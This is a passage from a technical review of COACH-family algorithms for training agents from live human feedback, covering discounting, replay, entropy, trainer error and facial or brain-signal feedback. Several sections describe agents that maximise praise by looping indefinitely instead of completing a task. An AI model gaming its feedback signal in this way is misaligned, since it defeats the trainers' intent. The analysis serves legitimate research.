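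The weight would cause problems on a robot. The TurtleBot acted about 30 times a second, and its trainer did not divide the session into episodes. With γ = 0.99, a signal given after ten seconds would have about 5% of its original effect, and one given after two minutes would have almost no effect. The +4 that completed the lure training would have taught the robot almost nothing. Raising γ to 0.9999 would avoid this, but E-COACH would then also spread each signal almost evenly over the whole session.

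### Policy feedback and the end of an episode

Shah and colleagues argue that, under policy feedback, an agent that maximises its total praise will copy the target policy. An agent that matches the target at every step receives 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ). A mismatch at step k removes γ^k from that total, so any other behaviour earns less.

A supporting theorem extends this to the task. If the learned policy differs from a praise-maximising policy by at most δ, measured in action probabilities and weighted by how often the agent visits each state, its loss on the task is at most δ times the largest absolute value any policy can have on that task. But this theorem assumes that E-COACH gets within δ of the best policy. The first theorem guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point (a point where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads upwards), and either can be much worse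 than the best policy.

The sum also assumes that the run never ends. When reaching the goal ends the episode, repeating a loop that earns praise, as in the earlier example, can collect far more praise than finishing. The target policy then no longer collects the most praise, so the proof fails for tasks in which a robot goes to a ball and stops.

A trainer could fix this by continuing to give 1 at every step after the agent arrives or, if γ is 0.99, by giving a single signal of 100 on arrival, which has the same discounted value. Making the task continuing, so that praise carries over between runs, would not work with E-COACH, which clears its trace at the start of each episode.

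Evidence from human trainers suggests that the failure is common. Knox and Stone took models of the feedback that 19 people had given in Mountain Car and trained new agents to maximise the total predicted feedback. With γ = 1, all 19 agents performed as badly as possible, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Those people had trained TAMER agents, which act only on the immediate signal, and might have given different feedback to agents that plan ahead. So in a second experiment, Knox and Stone had 42 people train agents that used discount factors from 0 to 1. In 35 of the 42 models, the agent could collect praise indefinitely by going round a loop. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) warn of the same failure when a trainer rewards only the actions that fit the goal, which is policy feedback.

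The original COACH avoids the problem when λ = 0, because there is no trace and each action gets only its own label. If each state has its own parameters and the matching action has probability p, the average update raises that action's score by α × p × (1 − p) and lowers the scores of all the others. The agent therefore moves towards the target policy in every state it visits, and neither γ nor the end of the episode affects this. This version contradicts the claim by Shah and colleagues that COACH converges to a poor policy under policy feedback for the same reason as under reward feedback. COACH's good result with action feedback in the 2017 grid is also evidence against that claim.

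### Advantage feedback and long traces

For advantage feedback, Shah and colleagues' proof uses the fact that advantages average to zero under the agent's own policy. Once the agent has taken an action, the advantages of its later actions therefore add nothing, on average, to the credit for that action. Only the action's own advantage remains, weighted by γ^t, which gives the policy gradient.

The same fact shows that E-COACH's long trace is useless here. Without it, the average update would be the same and individual updates would be less noisy. Suppose an episode has ten steps, a typical advantage is about 1 in either direction, and γ is close to 1. The first action gets credit for its own advantage plus the nine later ones. The later ones are uncorrelated, so their sum is typically about √9 = 3 away from zero, which makes the noise three times as large as the signal.

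A human trainer's signals arrive late, so a robot needs a short trace to credit the right action. Later feedback cancels out over a long trace only if it averages to zero. If the trainer mostly praises, a long trace credits early actions with all the later praise, which rewards long episodes.

A designer has to choose the length of COACH's eligibility trace before knowing which kind of feedback the trainer will give. Reward feedback needs a long trace, while policy feedback is safest with none.

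### E-COACH in practice

Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH, Q-learning and TAMER on a 10 × 10 grid, in ten runs of 150 episodes with at most 1,000 steps per episode. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with reward feedback, because it uses only the immediate signal, and had difficulty with advantage feedback. This version of TAMER used the standard correction towards the feedback instead of the additive rule, so that rule cannot fully explain TAMER's poor results in 2017.

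The experiment supports the claim that E-COACH can learn from each kind of feedback, but it does not show that E-COACH improves on COACH, because Shah and colleagues did not test COACH.

Q-learning's success with policy feedback is also puzzling, since the similar action feedback in the 2017 experiment made it avoid the goal. Shah and colleagues do not report their discount factor, and below about 0.62 the agent would not gain by going round the loop. They also measured average reward, and if that reward was the feedback itself, a looping agent would have scored well too.

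### Whether COACH converges under advantage feedback

Shah and colleagues state in their abstract that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback. In their section on advantage feedback, they state that it should converge, citing MacGlashan and colleagues' argument. An algorithm can converge to a suboptimal policy, but that argument is for convergence to a local optimum, and it depends on the discounted distribution of states, which COACH does not follow.

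Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, studied the same omission in ordinary reinforcement learning. They built an example that shows how much harm it can do. An agent chooses between A and B twice, and a single parameter sets the probability of A for both choices:

- At the first choice, A earns +1 and B earns −1.
- At the second choice, A earns −2 and leads to +100, while B earns +2 and leads to −100.

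Always choosing A earns 99 and always choosing B earns −99. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, so A is better by 2 at the first choice and B is better by 4 at the second. With the correct weights of 1 and 0, only the first choice affects the update, and the agent learns A. Without the weights, the second choice outweighs the first and the agent learns B, which is the worst policy whether one counts only the first reward or all of them.

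COACH without a trace would make this same update if a trainer gave it the exact advantage with γ = 0. The abstract is therefore correct, but the reassurance in the text is wrong unless γ is 1, when all the weights are 1 and the objection no longer applies.

A trainer with γ = 0 would be odd, since anyone who could foresee the +100 would praise A. But Nota and Thomas write that similar examples exist for discount factors of 0.99 or higher in long tasks. The shared parameter also has parallels in practice, since the TurtleBot used the same weights for every image and a neural network shares its parameters between states.

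Other work makes the omission look less serious. Nota and Thomas reviewed eight popular policy-gradient algorithms and found that all of them leave out the weight, though only one of the eight original papers mentions it. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) also describe leaving it out as the usual practice in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They interpret the omission as giving the agent an auxiliary task, an extra thing to learn that can help with the main one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recount tests in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* in which the uncorrected algorithm did better than a corrected version on some tasks.

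Wang and colleagues also prove that the unweighted update reaches the best possible policy if each state has its own parameters, every state can be a starting state, and the agent follows the average update with no noise. Under these conditions, leaving out the weights affects only the speed of learning, making it faster or slower. For policies with shared parameters, they prove that the error in the update's direction shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ, so their bound on the error is about a tenth as large at γ = 0.99 as at 0.9. When they trained neural networks on three small tasks, the weighted and unweighted versions generally became more alike as γ approached 1.

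There is also a case for leaving out the discount weight. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) points out that the discounted objective rarely reflects what practitioners want in episodic tasks, and treats the unweighted update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted objective. The undiscounted objective suits most robot training, since a person teaching a robot to follow a ball, for example, cares about the tenth second at least as much as the first.

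### What a local optimum promises

MacGlashan and colleagues claim that COACH converges to a local optimum, but the standard result is only that the gradient shrinks towards zero, which can also happen at a saddle point. That result assumes correct weights, suitable learning rates, and performance that has an upper limit and changes smoothly with the parameters.

Without the weights, there may be no performance measure that the policy locally optimises. Nota and Thomas show this with an agent that makes two choices, each with its own parameter, and earns a reward of 1 if both are right. If the updates were the slopes of some performance measure, raising the first parameter would change the second slope by exactly as much as raising the second parameter changes the first. Here the two effects differ by a factor of γ, so no such measure exists. The agent still learns the right behaviour because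 both updates always point towards the correct choice. An update that isn't a gradient can therefore work well, but showing that it does requires a different argument.

Even perfect feedback and correct weights can leave an agent at a poor local optimum. Suppose a robot turns left or right twice, and its camera image at the second turn is the same whichever way it went first. Two right turns earn a reward of 10, two left turns earn 5, and one of each earns nothing. If the robot turns right 20% of the time at each turn, a first turn to the right is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, and a first turn to the left is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. The values at the second turn are the same on average. A trainer who gives exact advantages will therefore teach the robot to turn left twice and earn 5. The same trainer would lead the robot to 10 only if it already turned right more than a third of the time.

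With policy feedback and λ = 0, the robot would not get stuck here, because a trainer who wants two right turns would praise every right turn from the start, even those the robot then wastes.

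## Deep COACH: learning from pixels

Arumugam and colleagues replaced the TurtleBot's hand-built image features with a deep network. Their agent receives a colour image of 84 × 84 pixels, or 21,168 numbers, and has to find out which of them matter. To make one person's feedback go far enough, Deep COACH keeps the COACH update and adds devices that either leave the trainer less to teach or extract more learning from each signal. Some of them break assumptions behind the convergence argument. (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, gave the same name, or D-COACH for short, to a different method that learns from corrections.)

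### A frozen encoder and a small head

Most of the network learns before the trainer gives any feedback. Arumugam and colleagues let an agent act at random in Minecraft, collected 10,000 images and used them to train an encoder. The encoder, which is like the one in Warnell and colleagues' Deep TAMER, compresses each image to 100 numbers. A second network rebuilds the image from those numbers, and training reduces the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, so nobody has to label anything. The researchers then froze the encoder's five layers and fed its output to the policy.

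The trainer's feedback changes only the "head", two further layers with at most 30 hidden units, which turn the 100 numbers into a probability for each action. With 30 hidden units and three actions, the head has about 3,100 adjustable parameters, compared with roughly 900,000 in the encoder. Freezing the encoder also prevents feedback on one task from damaging what the network has learned about images in general, so a trainer can reuse the encoder for a new task in the same world. Arumugam and colleagues used one encoder for both of their tasks.

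A frozen encoder can also lose something the trainer cares about. The squared error weights all pixels equally, so a distant object that covers 20 of the 7,056 pixels adds little to it. If the encoder blurs that object, feedback cannot teach the head to respond to it. The Minecraft room was an easy case because it had a single gold block, always in the centre, and the encoder had trained on images from the same environment. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that learning from recorded demonstrations of a task, where available, could replace this encoder training and give the trainer a reasonable policy to start from.

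### One step of training

Once the encoder is ready, the agent repeats the following steps:

1. It computes the action probabilities for the current image, takes the most probable action and records the probability that action had.
2. It adds the image, action and probability from one step earlier to a list called a window, together with any feedback that has just arrived. The gap of one step allows for the trainer's reaction time.
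3. If the trainer gave +1 or −1, it cuts the window to its ten latest entries, stores it in a replay buffer and starts an empty window.
4. It draws 16 stored windows at random. For each one it builds an eligibility trace, starting from zero and working forwards: new e = 0.35 × e + ratio × ∇ log π(s, a). The ratio is the action's probability now divided by the probability recorded at the time. It then multiplies the finished trace by the window's feedback.
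5. It averages the 16 results, adds 1.5 times the gradient of the policy's entropy in the current state, and changes the head's parameters in that direction.

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. It is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action is certain.

Within a window, the last action has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.35, the next 0.12 and the one before that 0.04. By the tenth action the weight is below 0.0001, so the limit of ten has almost no effect. In practice, a signal applies to the last two or three actions. The lure training that worked on the TurtleBot depended on crediting a long stretch of behaviour at once. A trainer could not do this with Deep COACH, which also has only one trace and no +4 button.

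Each window starts after the previous signal, so each action gets credit from at most one signal. This removes the resemblance to reward maximisation that the traces in Real-time COACH had brought back. But the trainer can no longer strengthen a judgement by pressing the button again on the next step, because the second press applies to a new window.

### What replay adds

Each signal changes the policy once in the original COACH, but can change it hundreds of times in Deep COACH. Suppose a trainer gives 100 signals at regular intervals over 500 steps. The agent draws 16 windows per step, or about 8,000 in all, so it uses each signal 80 times on average. The uses are spread unevenly because early signals are drawn from a smaller pool and over more steps. The agent uses the first signal about 415 times, the fifty-first about 55 times and the last about once.

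With replay, the policy also keeps changing when the trainer gives no feedback, unlike in the original algorithm. At every step, a Deep COACH agent learns from stored windows, while the entropy term pushes the policy towards equal action probabilities. Without replay, the entropy term would gradually undo what the agent had learned. A satisfied trainer can still stop giving feedback, but the agent's behaviour may change afterwards.

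The update assumes that the current policy chose the actions, but the replay buffer holds actions that earlier policies chose. The probability ratio corrects for this difference. If turning left had a probability of 0.5 when the agent did it and has 0.8 now, the ratio is 1.6, and if it now has 0.1, the ratio is 0.2. Dividing by the old probability cancels the effect of how often the old policy took the action, and multiplying by the new one replaces it with how often the current policy would take it. The ratio does not correct for how often the agent visits each place. An agent that spent its first minutes stuck in corners will keep training on views of corners long after it has stopped going there.

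### Why the policy stays undecided

A confident policy changes slowly, and a trainer who presses a button and sees no change will soon give up. Suppose a state has three actions and the policy uses the simple softmax update from the earlier worked example, with a learning rate of 0.5. If the preferred action has a probability of 98% and the other two have 1% each, the trainer has to criticise the preferred action about 70 times in a row before another overtakes it. If the preferred action starts at 60% and the others at 20% each, four criticisms are enough.

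The entropy term keeps the policy in that second condition. Suppose the trainer always praises the same action in one state, every window contains a single step and all the ratios are 1. If that action has probability p and each of the other two actions has probability q, the praise pushes its score up by 1 − p and the entropy term pulls it down by 1.5 × p × (1 − p) × ln(p/q), both multiplied by the learning rate. These effects balance when p is about 0.60. Even with constant praise, the action's probability therefore stays low enough for a few criticisms to change the agent's preference. Real windows contain several steps and real ratios vary, so the balance point will differ, but a coefficient of 1.5 is clearly strong.

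Arumugam and colleagues had a further reason to keep the policy from becoming very confident. A less confident policy can recover when trainers make mistakes or when a window contains actions that the trainer did not mean to judge.

Deep COACH always takes the most probable action, because a trainer would find the agent's behaviour hard to interpret if it sampled actions when their probabilities were close. The agent therefore behaves consistently even when the probabilities are close, and a small change in them can immediately change its behaviour.

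### The Minecraft tests

Both tasks took place in a room of 10 × 10 squares with the gold block in the middle. The agent could move forward, rotate left or rotate right, and it continued the chosen movement until its next decision. Arumugam and colleagues recorded a task reward to measure progress, but the agent never received it.

In the goal-navigation task, the agent started at a random place and had to reach the block within 200 steps. In the other task, it had to patrol the perimeter clockwise for 500 steps, a behaviour that is hard to express as a reward. To assess the patrol, the researchers measured the agent's distance from the centre and the angle at the centre between its starting and current positions. An agent that spins in a corner also keeps a steady distance, so only the angle shows whether it is going round.

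They compared Deep COACH with Deep TAMER and with the original COACH, which used a linear policy on top of the same pre-trained encoder.

| Task | Deep COACH | Deep TAMER | Linear COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the gold block (five trials) | Reached it consistently after a few episodes | Reached it consistently after a few episodes | Completed some episodes, failed others entirely |
| Patrol the perimeter (three runs) | Regular clockwise laps, with a few lapses | Followed the perimeter slowly, with frequent stops | No regular pattern |

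Deep COACH needed fewer than 100 signals and 10 to 15 minutes for each task, not counting the work on the encoder. Arumugam and colleagues compare it with an approach in which people repeatedly choose between two short clips and a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises a reward inferred from their choices. That approach can need millions of steps of experience, while the patrol took 500. But the tasks differ so much that this is weak evidence of the two methods' relative efficiency.

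The gold-block task may have been very easy. Arumugam and colleagues write that the agent starts facing the block. If they mean this literally, the agent could reach it just by moving forward, and the trainer had little else to teach. The patrol task is the better test because the agent must turn at the right places. The three algorithms also differed most on it.

The length of a step is unclear. Arumugam and colleagues describe a single step as just over a second, but they also say they slowed Minecraft's internal clock from 50 to 250 milliseconds per tick to give the trainer time to react, and they equate this with four actions a second. The other figures fit the longer step better. If 500 steps took 10 to 15 minutes, each lasted 1.2 to 1.8 seconds, whereas at four actions a second the whole patrol would have taken about two minutes. The "four actions" may be four clock ticks. The difference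 matters to anyone reusing the settings, because a delay of one step and a trace that fades after three cover much less time if each step lasts a quarter of a second.

Either way, the agent acted much more slowly than the TurtleBot. Its trainers gave up to 100 signals in 500 steps, or up to one for every five decisions, so they could judge individual actions, which the TurtleBot's trainer could not do.

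### How the feedback changed during training

Most of the feedback was criticism of wrong actions early in training, with a smaller amount of praise. On both tasks, the trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, and they gave almost none near the end of the patrol.

Arumugam and colleagues take the decline in both praise and criticism as a sign that the feedback depended on the agent's policy. Only the decline in praise supports this. A trainer who applied a fixed standard of right and wrong would also criticise less as the agent made fewer mistakes, but an agent that does more things right should get more praise.

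The end of the patrol is more informative because the trainers briefly gave more feedback again, to correct lapses in the agent's behaviour, before they stopped entirely. Fatigue, the usual alternative explanation for declining feedback, would not produce a rise just when the agent got worse. The trainers were evidently still watching and stopped because there was nothing to correct. However, they were two of the paper's authors and knew what pattern the theory predicted, so people without that knowledge might behave differently.

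During the lapses, the agent left the perimeter and cut through the middle of the room. Arumugam and colleagues attribute them to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while it trains on something else. A few unrepresentative windows drawn from the replay buffer were enough to disrupt the policy temporarily, but later draws almost always restored the right behaviour. The high entropy that lets the trainer change the agent's behaviour quickly probably lets a few such windows change it quickly too.

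### Why the other algorithms did worse

Linear COACH sometimes kept repeating a single action whatever the trainer did, because it had no entropy term to prevent an overconfident policy. Arumugam and colleagues saw this happen even with a small learning rate. They suspect the cause is mapping many inputs directly to a few outputs. In a linear policy, one feedback signal changes an action's score for the same image in proportion to the sum of the squared features, so with 100 large features, even a small learning rate could produce a large change.

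The comparison does not show which of Deep COACH's modifications improved its performance, because the linear agent lacked the hidden layer, the replay buffer and the entropy term, and also used a different optimiser (the procedure that turns a gradient into a change of parameters). Arumugam and colleagues call their modifications critical for learning from images, but they report no tests in which they removed them one at a time. The encoder alone was not enough, since linear COACH had it too and still failed.

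Early in training, Deep TAMER needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour changed. On the patrol, it sometimes got stuck alternating between left and right turns, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the alternation to how Deep TAMER assigns credit. They set it to spread each signal evenly over everything that happened 0.2 to 2 seconds earlier. Each step took just over a second, so the interval usually covered two or three actions, and praise for a left turn could also raise the score of a right turn just before or after it.

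Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, stress how much Deep TAMER depends on this interval, which ran from 0.28 to 4 seconds when the algorithm succeeded at Bowling. A longer interval would probably not have made it succeed in Minecraft, where the right action can change at every step, but a shorter one might have helped.

Less frequent replay may also explain some of Deep TAMER's slow start. Deep TAMER learned from its replay buffer once every ten steps, the interval Warnell and colleagues had used, while Deep COACH learned from its buffer at every step. Over a 500-step patrol, that is 50 rounds of replay against 500, although Deep TAMER also learned from each new signal as it arrived. Arumugam and colleagues chose all their settings by what they call prolonged but informal tuning, so they may have tried other intervals and found them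 no better. They do not say how much of the tuning went into each algorithm.

### Old praise for a new policy

The probability ratio corrects for changes in how likely an action is, but it doesn't update the trainer's feedback, which still reflects the policy the agent had at the time. COACH was designed to address this dependence of feedback on the current policy. Under the advantage model of MacGlashan and colleagues, a trainer never gives positive feedback to an agent following an optimal policy, so once an agent is perfectly trained, every +1 still in its buffer is out of date.

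Replaying praise for the best action pushes the policy in the right direction, but replaying praise for actions like the robot's detour can do harm. Suppose the agent first takes the detour when its probability is 0.35, and the trainer praises it three times. The detour's probability rises to 0.60. The trainer then decides the agent can do better and criticises the detour three times. When the agent later replays these windows, it divides each signal by the probability recorded with it, so each old +1 counts about 1.7 times (0.60 / 0.35) as much as each newer −1. The six signals therefore push the agent back towards the detour, and the trainer would need six criticisms to outweigh the three praises.

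The ratio therefore makes the problem worse in exactly the case COACH was designed for, because a trainer who rewards improvement praises an action while the agent still rarely takes it. A detour that returned after the trainer had corrected it would look much like the lapses in the patrol, but nothing in the results shows that stale praise caused those lapses.

Deep COACH's buffer had no size limit, so the first signals of a session stayed in use until the end. Discarding old windows would reduce the conflict, but the method has fewer than 100 signals to learn from, and some of the oldest may be the only feedback about places the agent no longer visits.

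The Minecraft tasks barely test this, because the trainers gave mostly criticism and walking through the middle of the room is equally wrong throughout a patrol. A fairer test would need a task that people teach in stages, first praising a rough version of the behavior that they later want the agent to abandon.

### Always taking the top action

Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind their update requires the agent to draw its actions at random. They judge that unreadable behaviour would be a bigger problem than departing from this requirement, and argue that the update still broadly reflects how the policy should change.

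The mismatch affects the ratio. When the agent takes its top action with a recorded probability of 0.4, the update treats that action as one that came up 40% of the time, although the agent was certain to take it. The agent had no chance of taking the other actions, and reweighting cannot make up for actions that never occur. One practical benefit is that the ratio can never exceed 3, because the top action out of three always has a probability of at least one third. In other algorithms, such ratios can become huge and make learning unstable.

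The choice matters most when a trainer praises too freely, because the top action gets all the praise and nothing offsets it. Whichever action happens to start slightly ahead in a given state therefore stays ahead. The entropy term limits how far that action's probability can rise, to about 60% in the simplified case above, but the agent still takes the action every time.

Criticism works well with this way of choosing actions. Feedback of −1 lowers the probability of the top action and raises the others. Because the probabilities are close together, another action soon takes over, and the trainer can judge that one. The agent searches by elimination, as a TAMER agent does. This is probably why Deep COACH succeeded in Minecraft despite departing from the theory, since its trainers mostly criticised and knew the algorithm. Many people lean towards praise, and with the same design their agents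 could get stuck.

### Evidence from other trainers and another team

The evidence so far comes from eight reported runs by two people who helped write the paper. They did a warm-up run before each reported one and left several hours between trials. The two performed about equally well. Arumugam and colleagues pooled their results and left a study with users new to the method to future work. Poole and Lee add that two tasks in one environment are too few to show how widely Deep COACH works, and that nobody had compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Arumugam and colleagues could have made that comparison in the gold-block task, for which they had already written a reward function.

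In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Variance-Reduced Policy-Dependant Human Feedback*, Sow and Taylor (2021) built their own version of Deep COACH and tested it on the gold-block task and on Bowling. Their manuscript is formatted as a conference paper but may not have passed peer review, so it deserves less weight than a published replication.

For the gold block they replaced the human trainer with a program that compared the agent's distance from the goal before and after each step. Over ten trials, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block consistently, as they had for Arumugam and colleagues. This confirms that the method can work for other researchers. It is weak evidence about learning from people, because the program's feedback contained no mistakes and was not affected by fatigue or rising standards. Rotating on the spot doesn't change the distance either, so the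 feedback did not directly distinguish good turns from bad ones. Both algorithms learned anyway, which fits the suspicion that moving forward is most of what this task requires, although a turn can also get some credit from the forward step after it.

Sow and Taylor were mainly interested in a third algorithm, which restores the critic. It treats feedback as reward and learns to predict the discounted sum of future feedback, so it can keep learning from its own predictions when the trainer gives none. It reached the block in fewer steps than the other two. But the trainer was a fully reliable program, so the experiment did not test the problems that arise when an algorithm treats people's praise as reward.

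Sow and Taylor used ten human trainers in Bowling, and the ranking was different. After 15 minutes, Deep TAMER had scored over 100 and was ahead of both Deep COACH and the version with a critic. Sow and Taylor attribute this to the game's sparse and delayed feedback. The settings they kept from Minecraft, including the ten-step window, may also have contributed. Warnell and colleagues' trainers had responded two to four seconds after the relevant actions. If each step lasted less than a fifth of a second, a ten-step window would not reach back to the throw, and Deep COACH would have credited the trainer's praise to whatever the agent did while the ball was rolling.

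## Inconsistent and absent trainers

When its trainer leaves, a COACH agent keeps what it has learned but stops improving. In the published demonstrations, the authors were the trainers, as is common in this field. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) note in *GUIDE* that most studies of live feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often including the people who designed the method. Ordinary trainers press the wrong button, react late, change their minds and get tired. Some of these faults only slow the agent's learning, but others teach it the wrong behaviour.

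### How a trainer's faults enter the update

Suppose a trainer means to give f but gives the opposite sign a fraction w of the time, whatever the action. The average signal is then

(1 − w) × f + w × (−f) = (1 − 2w) × f

The average update shrinks by the same factor, so the policy still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. But each signal is still +1 or −1, so the random part of the updates doesn't shrink. Over n signals, the useful part grows in proportion to n and the random part in proportion to √n. This trainer therefore has to give roughly 1 / (1 − 2w)² times as many signals as a trainer who makes no mistakes to reach the same ratio of useful to random change.

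| Wrong signs | Average update | Signals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1× |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6× |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8× |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3× |
| 40% | 20% | 25× |
| 50% | 0% | No number is enough |

Mistakes of this kind are noise and average out, but extra feedback only reinforces bias, where the mistakes favour a particular action. If a trainer gives one move the wrong sign 70% of the time, the factor for that move is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, and COACH steadily learns the opposite of what the trainer wants.

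Differences in scale are harmless with one trainer, but when several people train the same agent, the one who uses larger numbers has more influence. If the trainers want different things, the agent's learned behavior is biased towards what that person wants.

Drift in a trainer's feedback can act as noise or bias. If the trainer becomes stricter by the same amount for every action in a state, only the baseline changes, and this cancels out on average. It doesn't cancel in Deep COACH, because the agent always takes its top action, and a stricter trainer may start to criticise a correct one. If the trainer changes the goal, all the earlier feedback becomes wrong. Both algorithms then have to unlearn it, and Deep COACH also keeps replaying it.

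When a trainer's signal arrives late, the algorithm credits it to the wrong action. If that action is unrelated to what the trainer was judging, the signal is noise, and when 20% of signals are like this, the average update shrinks by 20%. If one action regularly follows another, the error is systematic. For example, a robot that always pauses after a good turn may learn to pause, because the reward for the turn is credited to the pause.

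Fatigue mostly makes trainers give fewer signals. A trainer who responds to a random half of the actions halves the average update, but one who stops watching whenever the robot gets close to the ball leaves that part of the task almost untrained.

### What ordinary trainers do

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues ran a much larger study, reported in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes using TAMER to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario. The visitors gave more and more feedback at first, then much less. The researchers discarded the data of 63 people, about 50 of whom had misunderstood the instructions, pressed the buttons at random or interrupted their relatives. A trainer who presses at random has an error rate of 50%, so COACH would learn nothing from them on average. A product for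 the public could not easily screen such people out.

The agents' game scores rose quickly and then fell. From watching the sessions, Li and colleagues concluded that many trainers had first taught Mario to run to the right, which completes the level, and then moved on to extras that earn no points, such as picking up mushrooms, which required undoing some of the running. The falling score therefore partly reflects a mismatch between the game's scoring and what the trainers wanted.

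People may also praise too much. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), Eggers, Dai and Gombolay asked 14 people to judge recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Half of the recordings showed clear failures. Participants gave on average 1.71 positive signals for every negative one, and 2.65 when the robot had a cute face on its screen. The difference between the faces could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Some of the praise may also have been deserved, because a failed attempt can still contain good moves. The museum visitors gave more balanced feedback, with about 107,000 positive and 100,000 negative signals.

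The bias matters most for Deep COACH, where the top action gets all the praise. Eggers and colleagues tried to correct for trainers who praise too much by having TAMER randomly turn some praise into criticism. Their method detects this by comparing the praise with the task's own reward, which a COACH agent doesn't have.

### Reading faces and brain signals

One way to reduce the trainer's work is to use reactions that take no effort, such as facial expressions. Li and colleagues filmed their trainers and taught a neural network to tell from two seconds of video whether a person was pressing the positive or the negative key. The network was right 66% of the time for people who saw no leaderboard and got no instructions about their faces, and 78% of the time for people who competed with their family or friends and had been told that their expressions would count. By the formula above, COACH's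 average update would be 32% of its full size at 66% accuracy and 56% at 78% accuracy.

The researchers tested this kind of learning only offline, by replacing the recorded key presses with the network's predictions and retraining TAMER agents. When the predictions were 78% accurate, the agents scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 when every sign was correct. In the other three conditions, they did little better than with random feedback. The network also made predictions only for moments when somebody had pressed a key, so it did not have to distinguish smiles about the game from other smiles.

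Reactions are harder to read when people aren't trying to teach. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi whose earnings determined the viewers' pay. Six of the researchers then watched the faces alongside a disguised version of the game and tried to rank three kinds of event by their reward. Only one of the six did significantly better than chance. The team still trained a network on these reactions and reports that an agent could use it to improve its policy from live faces.

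Brain signals are another possible source of feedback. When a person notices a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can record an error-related potential, a dip in voltage followed by a peak. Poole and Lee place the dip 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and the peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds, which is earlier than most button presses. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used recordings from 12 people. For most of them, a decoder trained on the other 11 recognised errors with 70% to 90% accuracy, so COACH's average update would be 40% to 80% of its full size. The researchers added the decoded signal to a simple task reward and trained a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of test runs, compared with none using the task reward alone and 54% using a detailed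 reward written by hand.

In a follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), Kim, Shin and Jang found that giving this noisy signal a moderate weight raised the success rate from 22% to 37%, while a larger weight lowered it to 14%. Results varied so much between runs that the exact figures mean little. Both studies replayed old recordings, so nobody watched the agent that was learning. Neither study could therefore show whether people's reactions fade or change during training.

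A decoder also produces a number at every step, so a satisfied trainer cannot stop giving feedback. If the decoder is wrong 20% of the time, an agent that does everything right would still receive criticism for one action in five.

### GUIDE: a model that replaces the trainer

Zhang and colleagues' method, GUIDE, lets the trainer leave after ten minutes. Until then, the trainer moves a mouse pointer over a window to show how well the agent is doing, and GUIDE records a value between −1 and 1 at every step. It assumes a fixed feedback delay of one or two seconds, depending on the task. It adds the value to the task's own reward and passes the sum to DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. GUIDE therefore treats feedback as a reward, which COACH was designed to avoid.

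Meanwhile, a second neural network learns to predict the trainer's value from the state and action. When the trainer leaves, this network's predictions replace the feedback, and training continues for another ten minutes.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who had no training in the tasks or the algorithm and told them only to assess the agent's performance. The three tasks, all learned from images, were a modified Bowling game, finding treasure in a maze that the agent could only partly see, and chasing a moving opponent through a maze. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with DDPG and another reinforcement learning algorithm, both without human feedback, and with a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions. They did not test COACH or Deep COACH.

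In Bowling, all methods performed about equally well. In the two mazes, GUIDE had a success rate up to 30% higher than DDPG alone and reached DDPG's level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE beat the adapted Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

This is good evidence that untrained people can help an agent through live feedback. It is weaker evidence against Deep TAMER, because Deep TAMER learned only from human feedback while GUIDE also had the task reward. The trainers also used different interfaces, giving Deep TAMER separate positive and negative signals and rating GUIDE on a continuous scale.

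The task reward probably also protected GUIDE from positive reward cycles. In the mazes, each step carried a reward of −1 and the trainer could add at most +1, so even constant full praise only brought the total to zero, while reaching the target gave +10. In a task without such a reward, an agent that maximised the same feedback might never finish.

Trainers differed a lot. People who scored higher on six short cognitive tests, especially two on mentally rotating and fitting shapes, tended to produce better agents. The strength of this relationship is unclear because the paper reports a correlation of 7.522, and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

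### Why a fixed model misreads changing feedback

Like TAMER, GUIDE's second network models feedback as a fixed function of the state and action. This model is wrong when feedback depends on the agent's current behaviour, even if the trainer never makes a mistake.

In the earlier example of the robot and the ball, suppose the trainer gives the exact advantage each time. The robot visits the far state 100 times early in training, when it goes forward on 10 visits, takes the detour on 10 and leaves on 80. It visits 100 times later, when it goes forward on 90 and takes the detour on 10. A model that fits all this feedback equally well predicts the average for each action:

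- forward: (10 × 7.29 + 90 × 0.09) / 100 = 0.81
- detour: (10 × 6.39 − 10 × 0.81) / 20 = 2.79
- leave: −1.71

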